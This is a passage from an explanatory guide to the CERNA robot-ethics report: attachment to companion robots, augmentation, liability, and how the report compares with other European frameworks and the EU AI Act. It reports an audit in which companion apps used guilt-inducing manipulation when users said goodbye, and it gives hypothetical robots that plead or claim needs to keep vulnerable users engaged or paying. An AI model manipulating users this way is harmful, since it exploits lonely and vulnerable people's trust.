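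The evidence on dependence is mixed. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week experiment with 981 people, in which those who used a chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. Daily use varied among participants, so lonelier people may simply have used it more. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. A follow-up four weeks later found that the word games were more habit-forming than the AI companion.

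Dependence may come more from how designers make a companion behave than from companionship itself. The same paper describes an audit in which five of six major companion apps used emotional manipulation when users said goodbye, such as making them feel guilty, and these tactics kept people talking longer. An evaluation under IVI-5 should therefore examine what the robot says when a resident wants to end a conversation.

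Nobody has good evidence yet on what happens over years. Of the studies Mehrabi and Ghezelbash combined, none that reported a duration lasted more than 12 weeks. *A five-case series of 18-month home use of a conversational companion robot* follows people for much longer, but five cases without a comparison group cannot settle the question. It cites a study by Lee and colleagues in which a doll-like robot reduced symptoms of depression after three months, but the effect was no longer evident at six. The care-home team should measure at both three and six months.

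The protocol should also plan for the robot's removal. In *Living with a robot at home*, a resident who had used a robot to see people remotely said, "I have a friend and he left." Another resident was indifferent because he could still telephone his family. Losing the robot when a trial's funding ends can hurt the people it helped most, so the protocol should specify who may keep the robot and what will replace it for those who can't.

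Under IVI-4, researchers whose projects bring children and robots together must also consider the effect on the child's emotional development, especially in early childhood. CERNA explains that fear, anger and joy appear in the first year of life, and embarrassment, guilt and empathy in the second. In the third year, children begin to absorb the rules of the people around them, and what they learn in these years helps them anticipate how others will feel and respond.

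Children visit care homes, so a care home's robot may need a check under IVI-4 even though no child is an intended user. Spending an hour with a great-grandmother's robot is much less concerning than being looked after by a robot nanny, and the team could reasonably just observe how children treat the robot. None of the trials described above studied children, so they offer no reassurance about a robot that spends every day with a toddler and do not answer CERNA's question about emotional development.

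### What the team may say about the robot (IVI-6)

Under IVI-6, researchers should be careful when they talk about a robot's emotional capacities or its imitation of life. The care home's brochure could say that the robot recognises certain tones of voice and replies in a sympathetic tone, but it should not say that the robot cares about residents or misses them.

Recommendation IVI-6 covers what researchers say, but the robot probably influences residents more than a brochure does. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, four weeks with warmer rather than colder chatbots raised people's belief that AI is actually conscious by about 5 points out of 100. A single conversation had no such effect. The team should also apply IVI-6 to the robot's own lines and remove any in which it claims to have been lonely overnight.

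### The CNRS ethics committee returns to attachment

In 2024, the ethics committee of the CNRS, known as COMETS, published an opinion, *The phenomenon of attachment to 'social' robots*, which endorses earlier recommendations, including CERNA's. The endorsement is hardly independent, because Raja Chatila and Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, who co-wrote CERNA's report, sat on the five-person working group. Catherine Pelachaud, one of its two rapporteurs, had also been among the nine people CERNA heard in preparing its report.

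COMETS extends the concern to chatbots, which CERNA left out because they have no physical body. It considers virtual robots more conducive to intimate conversation than physical ones, which move around in shared spaces. If that is right, CERNA excluded the machines most likely to cause the attachment it worried about.

COMETS directs its main criticism at public research. It says that work at the CNRS, Inria, the CEA and universities reinforces attachment "without giving sufficient thought to the intended purposes and effects". Researchers model hesitations and laughter to make conversation seem more human, develop elastic skin for robots, and use gender stereotypes to strengthen the bond with users. COMETS does not count how many projects neglect the ethical questions, so this is an informed judgement rather than a measurement. Still, it suggests that researchers were not routinely considering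 the question in IVI-1 ten years later. COMETS also recommends that researchers examine the advantages and disadvantages of giving robots a human form or simulated emotions, which is nearly the same as IVI-1.

Two of the report's observations would help the care-home team. It cites studies that find no solid scientific basis for claims that machines can read people's emotions, so a robot may respond cheerfully to a grieving resident. It also notes that researchers seem to be protected from attachment to the robots they build because they know how the robots work. Researchers' own reactions are therefore a poor guide to how residents will react, which is a good reason to involve future users, as IVI-5 requires.

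COMETS also calls for an observatory to collect data on how people use social robots, and for large, long-term studies in realistic conditions. CERNA had left evaluation to each project, but a single team rarely has the money or time to follow users for years.

### Surgical robots and medical ethics (RAH-1)

RAH-1 applies to assistive robots, including the care-home robot, as well as those that repair the body. Researchers must work with health professionals, carers and patients to weigh the safety and effectiveness of care against the person's autonomy, integrity and privacy. For example, a camera that could detect a fall in the bathroom would also film residents undressing. CERNA says that such conflicts have no general solution, and that researchers should consult medical ethics committees and ensure that technical experts take part.

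Surgeons using the surgical robots of 2014 watched the operation on a stereoscopic screen and moved the instruments with hand controls, while the machine steadied tremors and limited abrupt movements. Respondents to the Eurobarometer survey gave robot surgery 3.9 out of 10, but they may have imagined something quite different. The robots often allowed less invasive surgery and shorter hospital stays, but they cost about a million euros each, and CERNA wanted clinical evaluations to confirm that patients benefited.

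Operating through a screen may weaken a surgeon's sense of responsibility, even when the robot decides nothing. CERNA includes medical robots among the machines whose screens can create this "moral buffer", but it cites no study of surgeons. Responsibility becomes less clear as the robot does more. Some stitching was already partly automatic in 2014, and CERNA expected that robots might one day restrict a surgeon's movements to prevent mistakes. If the robot blocks a cut that the surgeon thinks necessary and the patient bleeds, both have contributed to the outcome. A project should record every movement the robot restricts, and ask surgeons after difficult operations which decisions they regard as their own.

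### Repairing the body and augmenting it (RAH-2)

Repair restores a lost function, while augmentation gives people abilities that humans do not naturally have. To connect an artificial hand controlled by nerve signals, surgeons redirect the nerves of the stump to sensors, and a processor turns the nerve signals into commands for the hand's motors. Retinal and cochlear implants send signals the other way, from a sensor to the nervous system. An artificial pancreas measures the patient's condition and calculates a dose of insulin, whereas an ordinary insulin pump follows a preset curve.

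For devices that repair a human function, RAH-2 requires researchers to preserve as much of the person's control over their own actions as possible. A prosthetic hand that grips without its wearer intending it would fail this condition. Researchers must also protect the person's other functions, which rules out an implant that restores some vision but disturbs the patient's concentration. A reviewer should therefore ask for tests of functions the device was not meant to affect.

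Whether a machine repairs or augments a person depends partly on who uses it. An exoskeleton, a motorised frame worn on the body, can help a tetraplegic person move or let a soldier carry much heavier loads. A repair may also augment the patient by accident, and CERNA points out that the patient may not welcome the new ability. CERNA does not count the runner Oscar Pistorius as an example of such augmentation, because he could not use his competition prostheses in everyday life.

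### Can an implant be reversible? (RAH-3)

An exoskeleton appears to meet RAH-3's requirement that a device be removable without harm or loss of original functions, since the wearer can take it off. But CERNA also asks whether people will want to give up such a device, or dread doing so because they have become psychologically or physically used to it. A team can test the physical part by measuring wearers' unaided strength before and after months of use.

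An implant is much harder to reconcile with the rule. Inserting and removing it both require surgery on a healthy person, which always carries some risk. Taken literally, the French words *sans dommage* ("without harm") would exclude almost every implant intended for augmentation. The English version by Grinbaum and colleagues rules out only "lasting harm", which a small device under the skin could plausibly avoid.

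Electrodes deep in the brain, which doctors use to reduce the symptoms of some severe forms of Parkinson's disease, are a more doubtful case under RAH-3. Doctors can switch off the current without an operation, but the electrodes stay in the brain, and RAH-3 requires that the device itself be removable. An implant that replaces a healthy organ or limb fails RAH-3 altogether, because removing it would not bring back the original.

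A team also can't show that its implant can be removed safely until someone has had it removed. Records from patients who have had similar medical implants removed would help, though healthy people may respond differently. For most implants, RAH-3 is therefore mainly a reason not to augment healthy people until that evidence exists, rather than a design requirement.

The rule is less strict for repair, since it would otherwise forbid artificial hearts that replace the patient's own. For repairs that might accidentally augment the patient, such as artificial limbs and brain stimulation, CERNA asks for reversibility only as far as possible. This gives a team an incentive to describe its project as repair, so a reviewer should look at what the device can do and who is likely to use it. If a hearing implant also picks up sounds beyond human hearing, the team should have to explain why it needs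 that range.

### People who are not augmented (RAH-4)

In RAH-4, CERNA asks researchers to consider how augmentation affects the social behaviour of people with and without it. The recommendation's title mentions discrimination, but its text only requires researchers to think about the question.

If a warehouse gives exoskeletons to half its workers and then raises the daily target to what an equipped worker can lift, the others have to work harder or accept an exoskeleton they did not want. The equipped workers can take theirs off in a minute, but they may lose their jobs if they stop using them. A trial that measures only the wearers' backs and muscles would miss both effects. The research team should also track the workload, injuries and pay of the workers without exoskeletons, and ask the employer before the trial whether it plans to change the targets.

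## How the report was received and how it compares with other robot ethics documents

CERNA was one of several European bodies that wrote guidance on robots between 2010 and 2017. To compare their guidance, suppose a laboratory and a small company are developing a companion robot for an 85-year-old woman who lives alone. The robot reminds her to take her medicine, chats with her, adjusts its tone to the mood it detects in her voice, and can phone her daughter.

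The oldest document compared here is the British *Principles of Robotics*, which researchers drafted in 2010 at a workshop held by the EPSRC, the public body that funds engineering research. The Danish Council of Ethics, a national committee with a general remit, made recommendations on social robots. RoboLaw, a project that received €1.5 million from the European Commission, published guidelines on regulating robotics in September 2014, weeks before CERNA's report. In February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on civil law rules for robots, with codes of conduct in an annex.

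The *Roboethics Roadmap* (2006) of EURON, the European robotics research network, preceded these documents and surveyed the ethical problems of each type of robot. In 2017, UNESCO's advisory commission on the ethics of science, COMEST, published a report that distinguishes robots with fixed programs from robots that learn.

### Who has to act

CERNA addresses its recommendations to researchers and their institutions. Grinbaum and colleagues confirm that they concern only people preparing, designing and carrying out a research project. A laboratory developing a robot would therefore have to work through the IVI recommendations on imitation and attachment, but a company could sell the same robot without consulting the report.

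The EPSRC principles also cover manufacturers and users, so they would still apply in the woman's flat, where her daughter might set up the robot's camera. Under the second principle, people should design and operate robots to comply with existing law, including privacy law, so the daughter would have to think about what the camera films.

An annex to CERNA's report summarises proposals from the Danish Council and RoboLaw, which mainly call for action by public authorities. The Danish Council recommends regulating private robots used around children and frail people. RoboLaw's researchers want lawmakers to define assistive robots for vulnerable people, and want the bodies that certify medical equipment to adapt their procedures to robots. These proposals place no requirements on the project team until the authorities act on them.

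The European Parliament addressed its resolution to the Commission, which alone can propose EU legislation, but the annex contains a voluntary code for robotics engineers. The code is based on beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice, the four principles commonly used in medical ethics. According to the European Parliament's summary of the committee stage, the annex also includes a code for research ethics committees reviewing robotics projects, and model licences for designers and users. The code for committees would complement CERNA's GEN-2, which recommends that institutions create such committees without specifying how they should judge a project.

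None of these documents is legally binding.

### Deception

The fourth EPSRC principle prohibits designing a robot deceptively to exploit vulnerable users, and requires making it clear that the robot is a machine. The drafters accepted that a robot pet may comfort someone, but worried that manufacturers might tell an attached owner that the robot has needs and charge for meeting them. If the woman's robot said it would feel unwell without a paid upgrade, it would clearly break this principle.

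CERNA has no equivalent prohibition, since IVI-6 only restricts what researchers say about a robot's emotions. If a team studied whether the robot needed to arouse emotion and concluded that pleading kept the woman engaged, it would have followed the wording of IVI-1, but the robot would still fail the British test.

The model licence for designers in the European Parliament's annex requires that people can identify a robot as a robot. This is easy in the flat, where the woman can see the machine, but harder on the telephone. If the robot calls the daughter in a natural voice, it should say that it is a robot.

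Some robot designs mislead people even when nobody makes a false claim. *Les robots et la loi* (Le Déaut and Sido, 2016) reports on a French parliamentary hearing in December 2015 at which the psychiatrist Serge Tisseron described a commercial robot whose head falls onto its chest when someone switches it off. He thought an elderly owner would feel she was watching her own death and would not switch it off again. He also complained that manufacturers put the off switch behind the robot's neck, where a person in a wheelchair or in bed can hardly reach it.

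A rule against deception might well not cover the way the robot's head falls when it is switched off. The evaluation with future users that CERNA requires under IVI-5 would probably reveal this problem, provided the team let older people switch the robot off themselves.

### Injury and legal status

If the robot told the woman to take her heart medicine twice and she ended up in hospital, the records that AUT-7 requires would help investigators find out why, but they would not determine who would have to pay compensation.

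The fifth EPSRC principle requires that people be able to find out who is legally responsible for any robot. The document suggests a public register or a licence like a car's, so that anyone with a legal claim would at least know whom to sue.

RoboLaw proposed a compensation fund. According to CERNA, the fund was meant to encourage robotics by reducing the financial risk to manufacturers, whose liability can be hard to establish. A fund might also pay the woman sooner, depending on its rules. The European Parliament asked the Commission to consider compulsory insurance backed by a fund. A committee of the Parliament also suggested that advanced robots carry a "black box" recording the data behind their decisions, which is similar to AUT-7.

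The documents differ most on whether a robot could have legal status. The British principles treat robots as products and hold only humans responsible. RoboLaw saw no reason for a new legal category between humans and machines, but accepted that a robot might have legal status for liability purposes, as a company does. The European Parliament went furthest, asking the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" in the long run. CERNA mentions proposals for robot rights and legal personality without taking a position.

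Legal personality would not help the injured woman unless someone insured the robot or gave it assets. An insurer can cover the robot's owner or manufacturer even if the robot is not a legal person. At the French hearing, Stéphane Pénet of the insurers' federation argued that existing liability law would work for robots with some adjustments. When a child damages something with a drone, for instance, the parents are liable and their insurance pays.

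| Document | Addressed to | Force | Deception | Liability | Legal status of robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPSRC principles | Designers, builders, users | Voluntary | No deceptive design that exploits vulnerable users | Someone identifiable must be responsible | Products |
| Danish Council of Ethics | Public authorities | Advice | No position in CERNA's summary | No position in CERNA's summary | No position in CERNA's summary |
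| RoboLaw | Lawmakers and regulators | Proposals | No position in CERNA's summary | Compensation fund | No new category, but a company-like status is possible |
| CERNA | Researchers and institutions | Recommendations | Study whether imitation is necessary | Records to help find the cause | No position |
| European Parliament | Commission; engineers, committees and users in the annex | Request for legislation; voluntary codes | Robots must be identifiable as robots | Insurance and a fund to be considered | "Electronic persons" to be considered |

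### Rules or questions

CERNA differs from those who wanted rules mainly in choosing to ask questions rather than set norms, on the ground that norms would soon be obsolete. At the hearing, Alexei Grinbaum added that it is too late to set norms once a product is on the market, because researchers decide how a technology will interact with people when they choose the direction of its development. This is a good reason to act early, but rules can also apply at the design stage, so CERNA's case against them rests on obsolescence.

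The case for rules starts with the woman in the flat, who can't know whether the laboratory considered her attachment to the robot and has no remedy if it didn't. The jurist Nathalie Nevejans, one of the nine people CERNA heard for its report, asked at the hearing whether a care robot could, on a doctor's advice, refuse someone a glass of alcohol or make her walk. Two teams could both follow AUT-1, the recommendation on when a human or robot may take control, and reach opposite answers. The buyer would not know which kind of robot she was getting.

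Nevejans did not want a single law covering every legal aspect of robotics, since industrial and surgical robots have little in common. She proposed a law on the ethics of robotics that the French Parliament would revise regularly, as it does bioethics law. This is a strong reply to CERNA, because if a rule may become outdated, that is a reason to schedule its revision. In a 2016 study for the European Parliament, she declared that "the time to legislate has come", even though robots were not yet widespread.

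In CERNA's favour, lawmakers can only regulate a problem that someone has noticed, and the people building a robot are often the first able to notice it. Rules written for other purposes can also do harm. Jean-Pierre Merlet, a roboticist at Inria, told the hearing that his team had waited two years for permission to test an instrumented walking frame at the university hospital in Nice. French law required the same procedure as for a new AIDS drug. He said American researchers got this type of permission in seven days.

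But Merlet also wanted rules that fitted his device. He said the lack of specific legislation or standards for assistive robots was holding back innovation, because manufacturers would not invest until they were certain of complying with the law.

Experience since 2014 suggests that CERNA exaggerated the danger of rules becoming obsolete. The British principle of transparency dates from 2010 and still applies easily to a talking robot. A rule that a bedridden person must be able to reach the off switch would also still apply. CERNA's own demand for reversible augmentation in RAH-3 is a norm, and it has not become obsolete. Rules tied to particular technologies become outdated more easily. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no specific obligations for general-purpose models of the kind behind today's chatbots, and legislators had to add them during the negotiations.

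CERNA's members objected to an ethics commission laying down norms for research, but not to all rules. Grinbaum told the hearing that the law urgently needed the categories of operator and user. Raja Chatila urged French industry to help write technical standards, since whoever sets them gains some control over the market.

Relying on researchers' own reflection has another weakness. CERNA's president, Max Dauchet, told two members of parliament that French public research rewards narrow specialists (De Ganay and Gillot, 2017, *Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée*). Researchers record interdisciplinary work on their evaluation forms, he said, but it never counts towards promotion. A roboticist who does what CERNA asks by spending months studying attachment with psychologists may therefore harm their career.

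### Reception in government and parliament

Some of the attention CERNA received was based on a misunderstanding. In March 2015 the deputy Jacques Cresta, in *Question écrite n° 75998*, asked the government who would be liable if a robot caused harm, mentioning the researcher, manufacturer, programmer, owner and the robot itself. He also stated that CERNA was studying the legal recognition of robots. In its report, published four months earlier, CERNA had declined to propose any changes to the law.

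The government answered Cresta in November 2015, almost eight months later, and did not correct him. It said that the spread of robots required changes in legislation. A working group under the national robotics plan had suggested building on existing work, notably that of CERNA and the research centre of the Saint-Cyr military academy. The government had asked the group to work with both bodies on practical proposals. It therefore treated CERNA as a useful contributor, but its answer cited none of the 26 recommendations.

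The parliamentary office that assesses scientific and technological choices (OPECST) held the hearing a month later, at the request of the chair of the National Assembly's law committee. In their conclusions, Le Déaut and Sido call CERNA's approach, including its efforts to include ethics in engineering courses, particularly relevant because attention to ethics is most effective when researchers are designing a robot. They also recommend adapting existing law case by case rather than passing a general law on robots.

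This is the clearest official praise for the report, but it came from a hearing that CERNA's members had helped shape. One of them, Claude Kirchner, suggested the themes of the three round tables and helped bring together many of the speakers. Chatila and Grinbaum spoke, as did three of the people CERNA had consulted.

Nevejans, whom CERNA had consulted, said a year after the report was published that work on the ethics of robotics was under way almost everywhere except in France. She may have meant academic research rather than official reports, but she did not mention CERNA's report.

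Oddly, after praising CERNA, the office called for in-depth reflection on three subjects on which CERNA had already made recommendations: autonomous decisions, the blurring of the line between humans and machines, and the reversibility of augmentation. The office also wanted the national bioethics committee to extend its work to digital science, which suggests that it did not think a commission created by research bodies was enough.

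Senator Dominique Gillot asked how the recommendations reached laboratories. Grinbaum replied that publishing a fifty-page opinion was not enough and that training was the best way to reach them. CERNA was organising a public day on the governance of algorithms and a summer school in 2016, and it was encouraging engineering schools and master's programmes to add short courses on ethics. Grinbaum gave no example of a laboratory that had changed a project because of the report.

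Gillot then co-wrote the office's 2017 report on artificial intelligence with the deputy Claude de Ganay. The two attended CERNA's five-day seminar at Arcachon in September 2016. Two months later Dauchet, CERNA's president, told them that it was "not visible outside the academic sphere" and might disappear in favour of another body. His remark is better evidence of the report's reach than the compliments at the hearing, and it suggests that reach was limited.

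De Ganay and Gillot make proposals close to CERNA's position. They advise against excessive legal constraints on research and want specialised degree courses to include the ethics of AI and robotics. But they also call for a charter on AI and robotics, and for a national institute to lead public debate on the principles that should govern both fields. A charter would give researchers common principles, which CERNA had deliberately not written.

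### Reception among roboticists

The English summary in *IEEE Robotics and Automation Magazine* introduced the report to professionals internationally in January 2017. All six members of the working group wrote it, so it shows how they wanted other roboticists to understand their work but is not evidence of how the report was received. Grinbaum and colleagues wrote that the recommendations "do not impinge on the freedom of research" and are not a complete set of principles. This assurance probably made the report easier for researchers to accept, but it also confirms that the recommendations were not meant to stop a project.

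Chatila influenced the profession more directly by chairing the initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems that the IEEE launched in 2016. The initiative went beyond asking questions and produced detailed guidance and proposals for technical standards. Chatila led both projects, but that alone is not a reason to credit CERNA with the IEEE's work.

### CERNA's later work and its successors

In 2017, CERNA published a report on machine learning research. It covers training data, the explanation of results and responsibility for systems that learn, including software that CERNA had excluded from its definition of a robot. Béranger (2020) includes the report's recommendations in an annex to *La responsabilité sociétale de l'intelligence artificielle*. Other annexes cover the data protection authority's advice on algorithms and the OECD's recommendation on AI.

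Dauchet was right that another body might take over. In December 2019 a pilot national committee for digital ethics began work under the national bioethics committee, with Kirchner as its director. Its opinions covered self-driving vehicles and, in 2021, conversational agents such as chatbots. Its permanent replacement, CCNEN, dates from 2024, and Kirchner became its president. Kirchner and Grinbaum had called for a national committee at the hearing.

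### What has become law

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, turns several of CERNA's questions into legal duties. Most apply to the provider (whoever develops an AI system and puts it on the market under their own name), and some apply to the organisation that uses the system.

The strictest duties apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include systems that recognise emotions from biometric data such as the voice, so the woman's robot would probably qualify. Its provider would have to design it so that a human can oversee it and stop it safely. This requirement settles much of what CERNA left open in AUT-1 and is consistent with Chatila's rule that humans must always be able to take over. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of their tendency to rely on the system too much, which is the trust bias of AUT-3. The system must record events automatically, as AUT-7 recommends,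 although the log need not explain its decisions.

The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026, or from 2 August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices that already need outside certification. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the first date to as late as December 2027 and the second to as late as August 2028. A team should check the amended text before planning around any of these dates.

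The disclosure duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious, so the robot should identify itself as one when it telephones the daughter. An organisation that uses emotion recognition must inform the people exposed to it. If a home-care service supplies the robot, the service must tell the woman that the robot analyses her mood. If her daughter buys it for her, there may be nobody with that duty, because the Act does not apply it to private individuals using AI for personal purposes.

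Since 2 February 2025 the Act has also banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The same robot could therefore read the woman's mood at home, but generally not the mood of a carer working there. Since the same date, the Act has banned systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age or disability and cause significant harm. This ban is narrower than the British principle against deceptive design, because a robot that talks a lonely person into a small purchase might not cause enough harm for the ban to apply.

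The Act largely exempts research and development before a system goes on the market, the stage CERNA's recommendations address. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so the laboratory could lose it as soon as it puts a prototype in the woman's flat.
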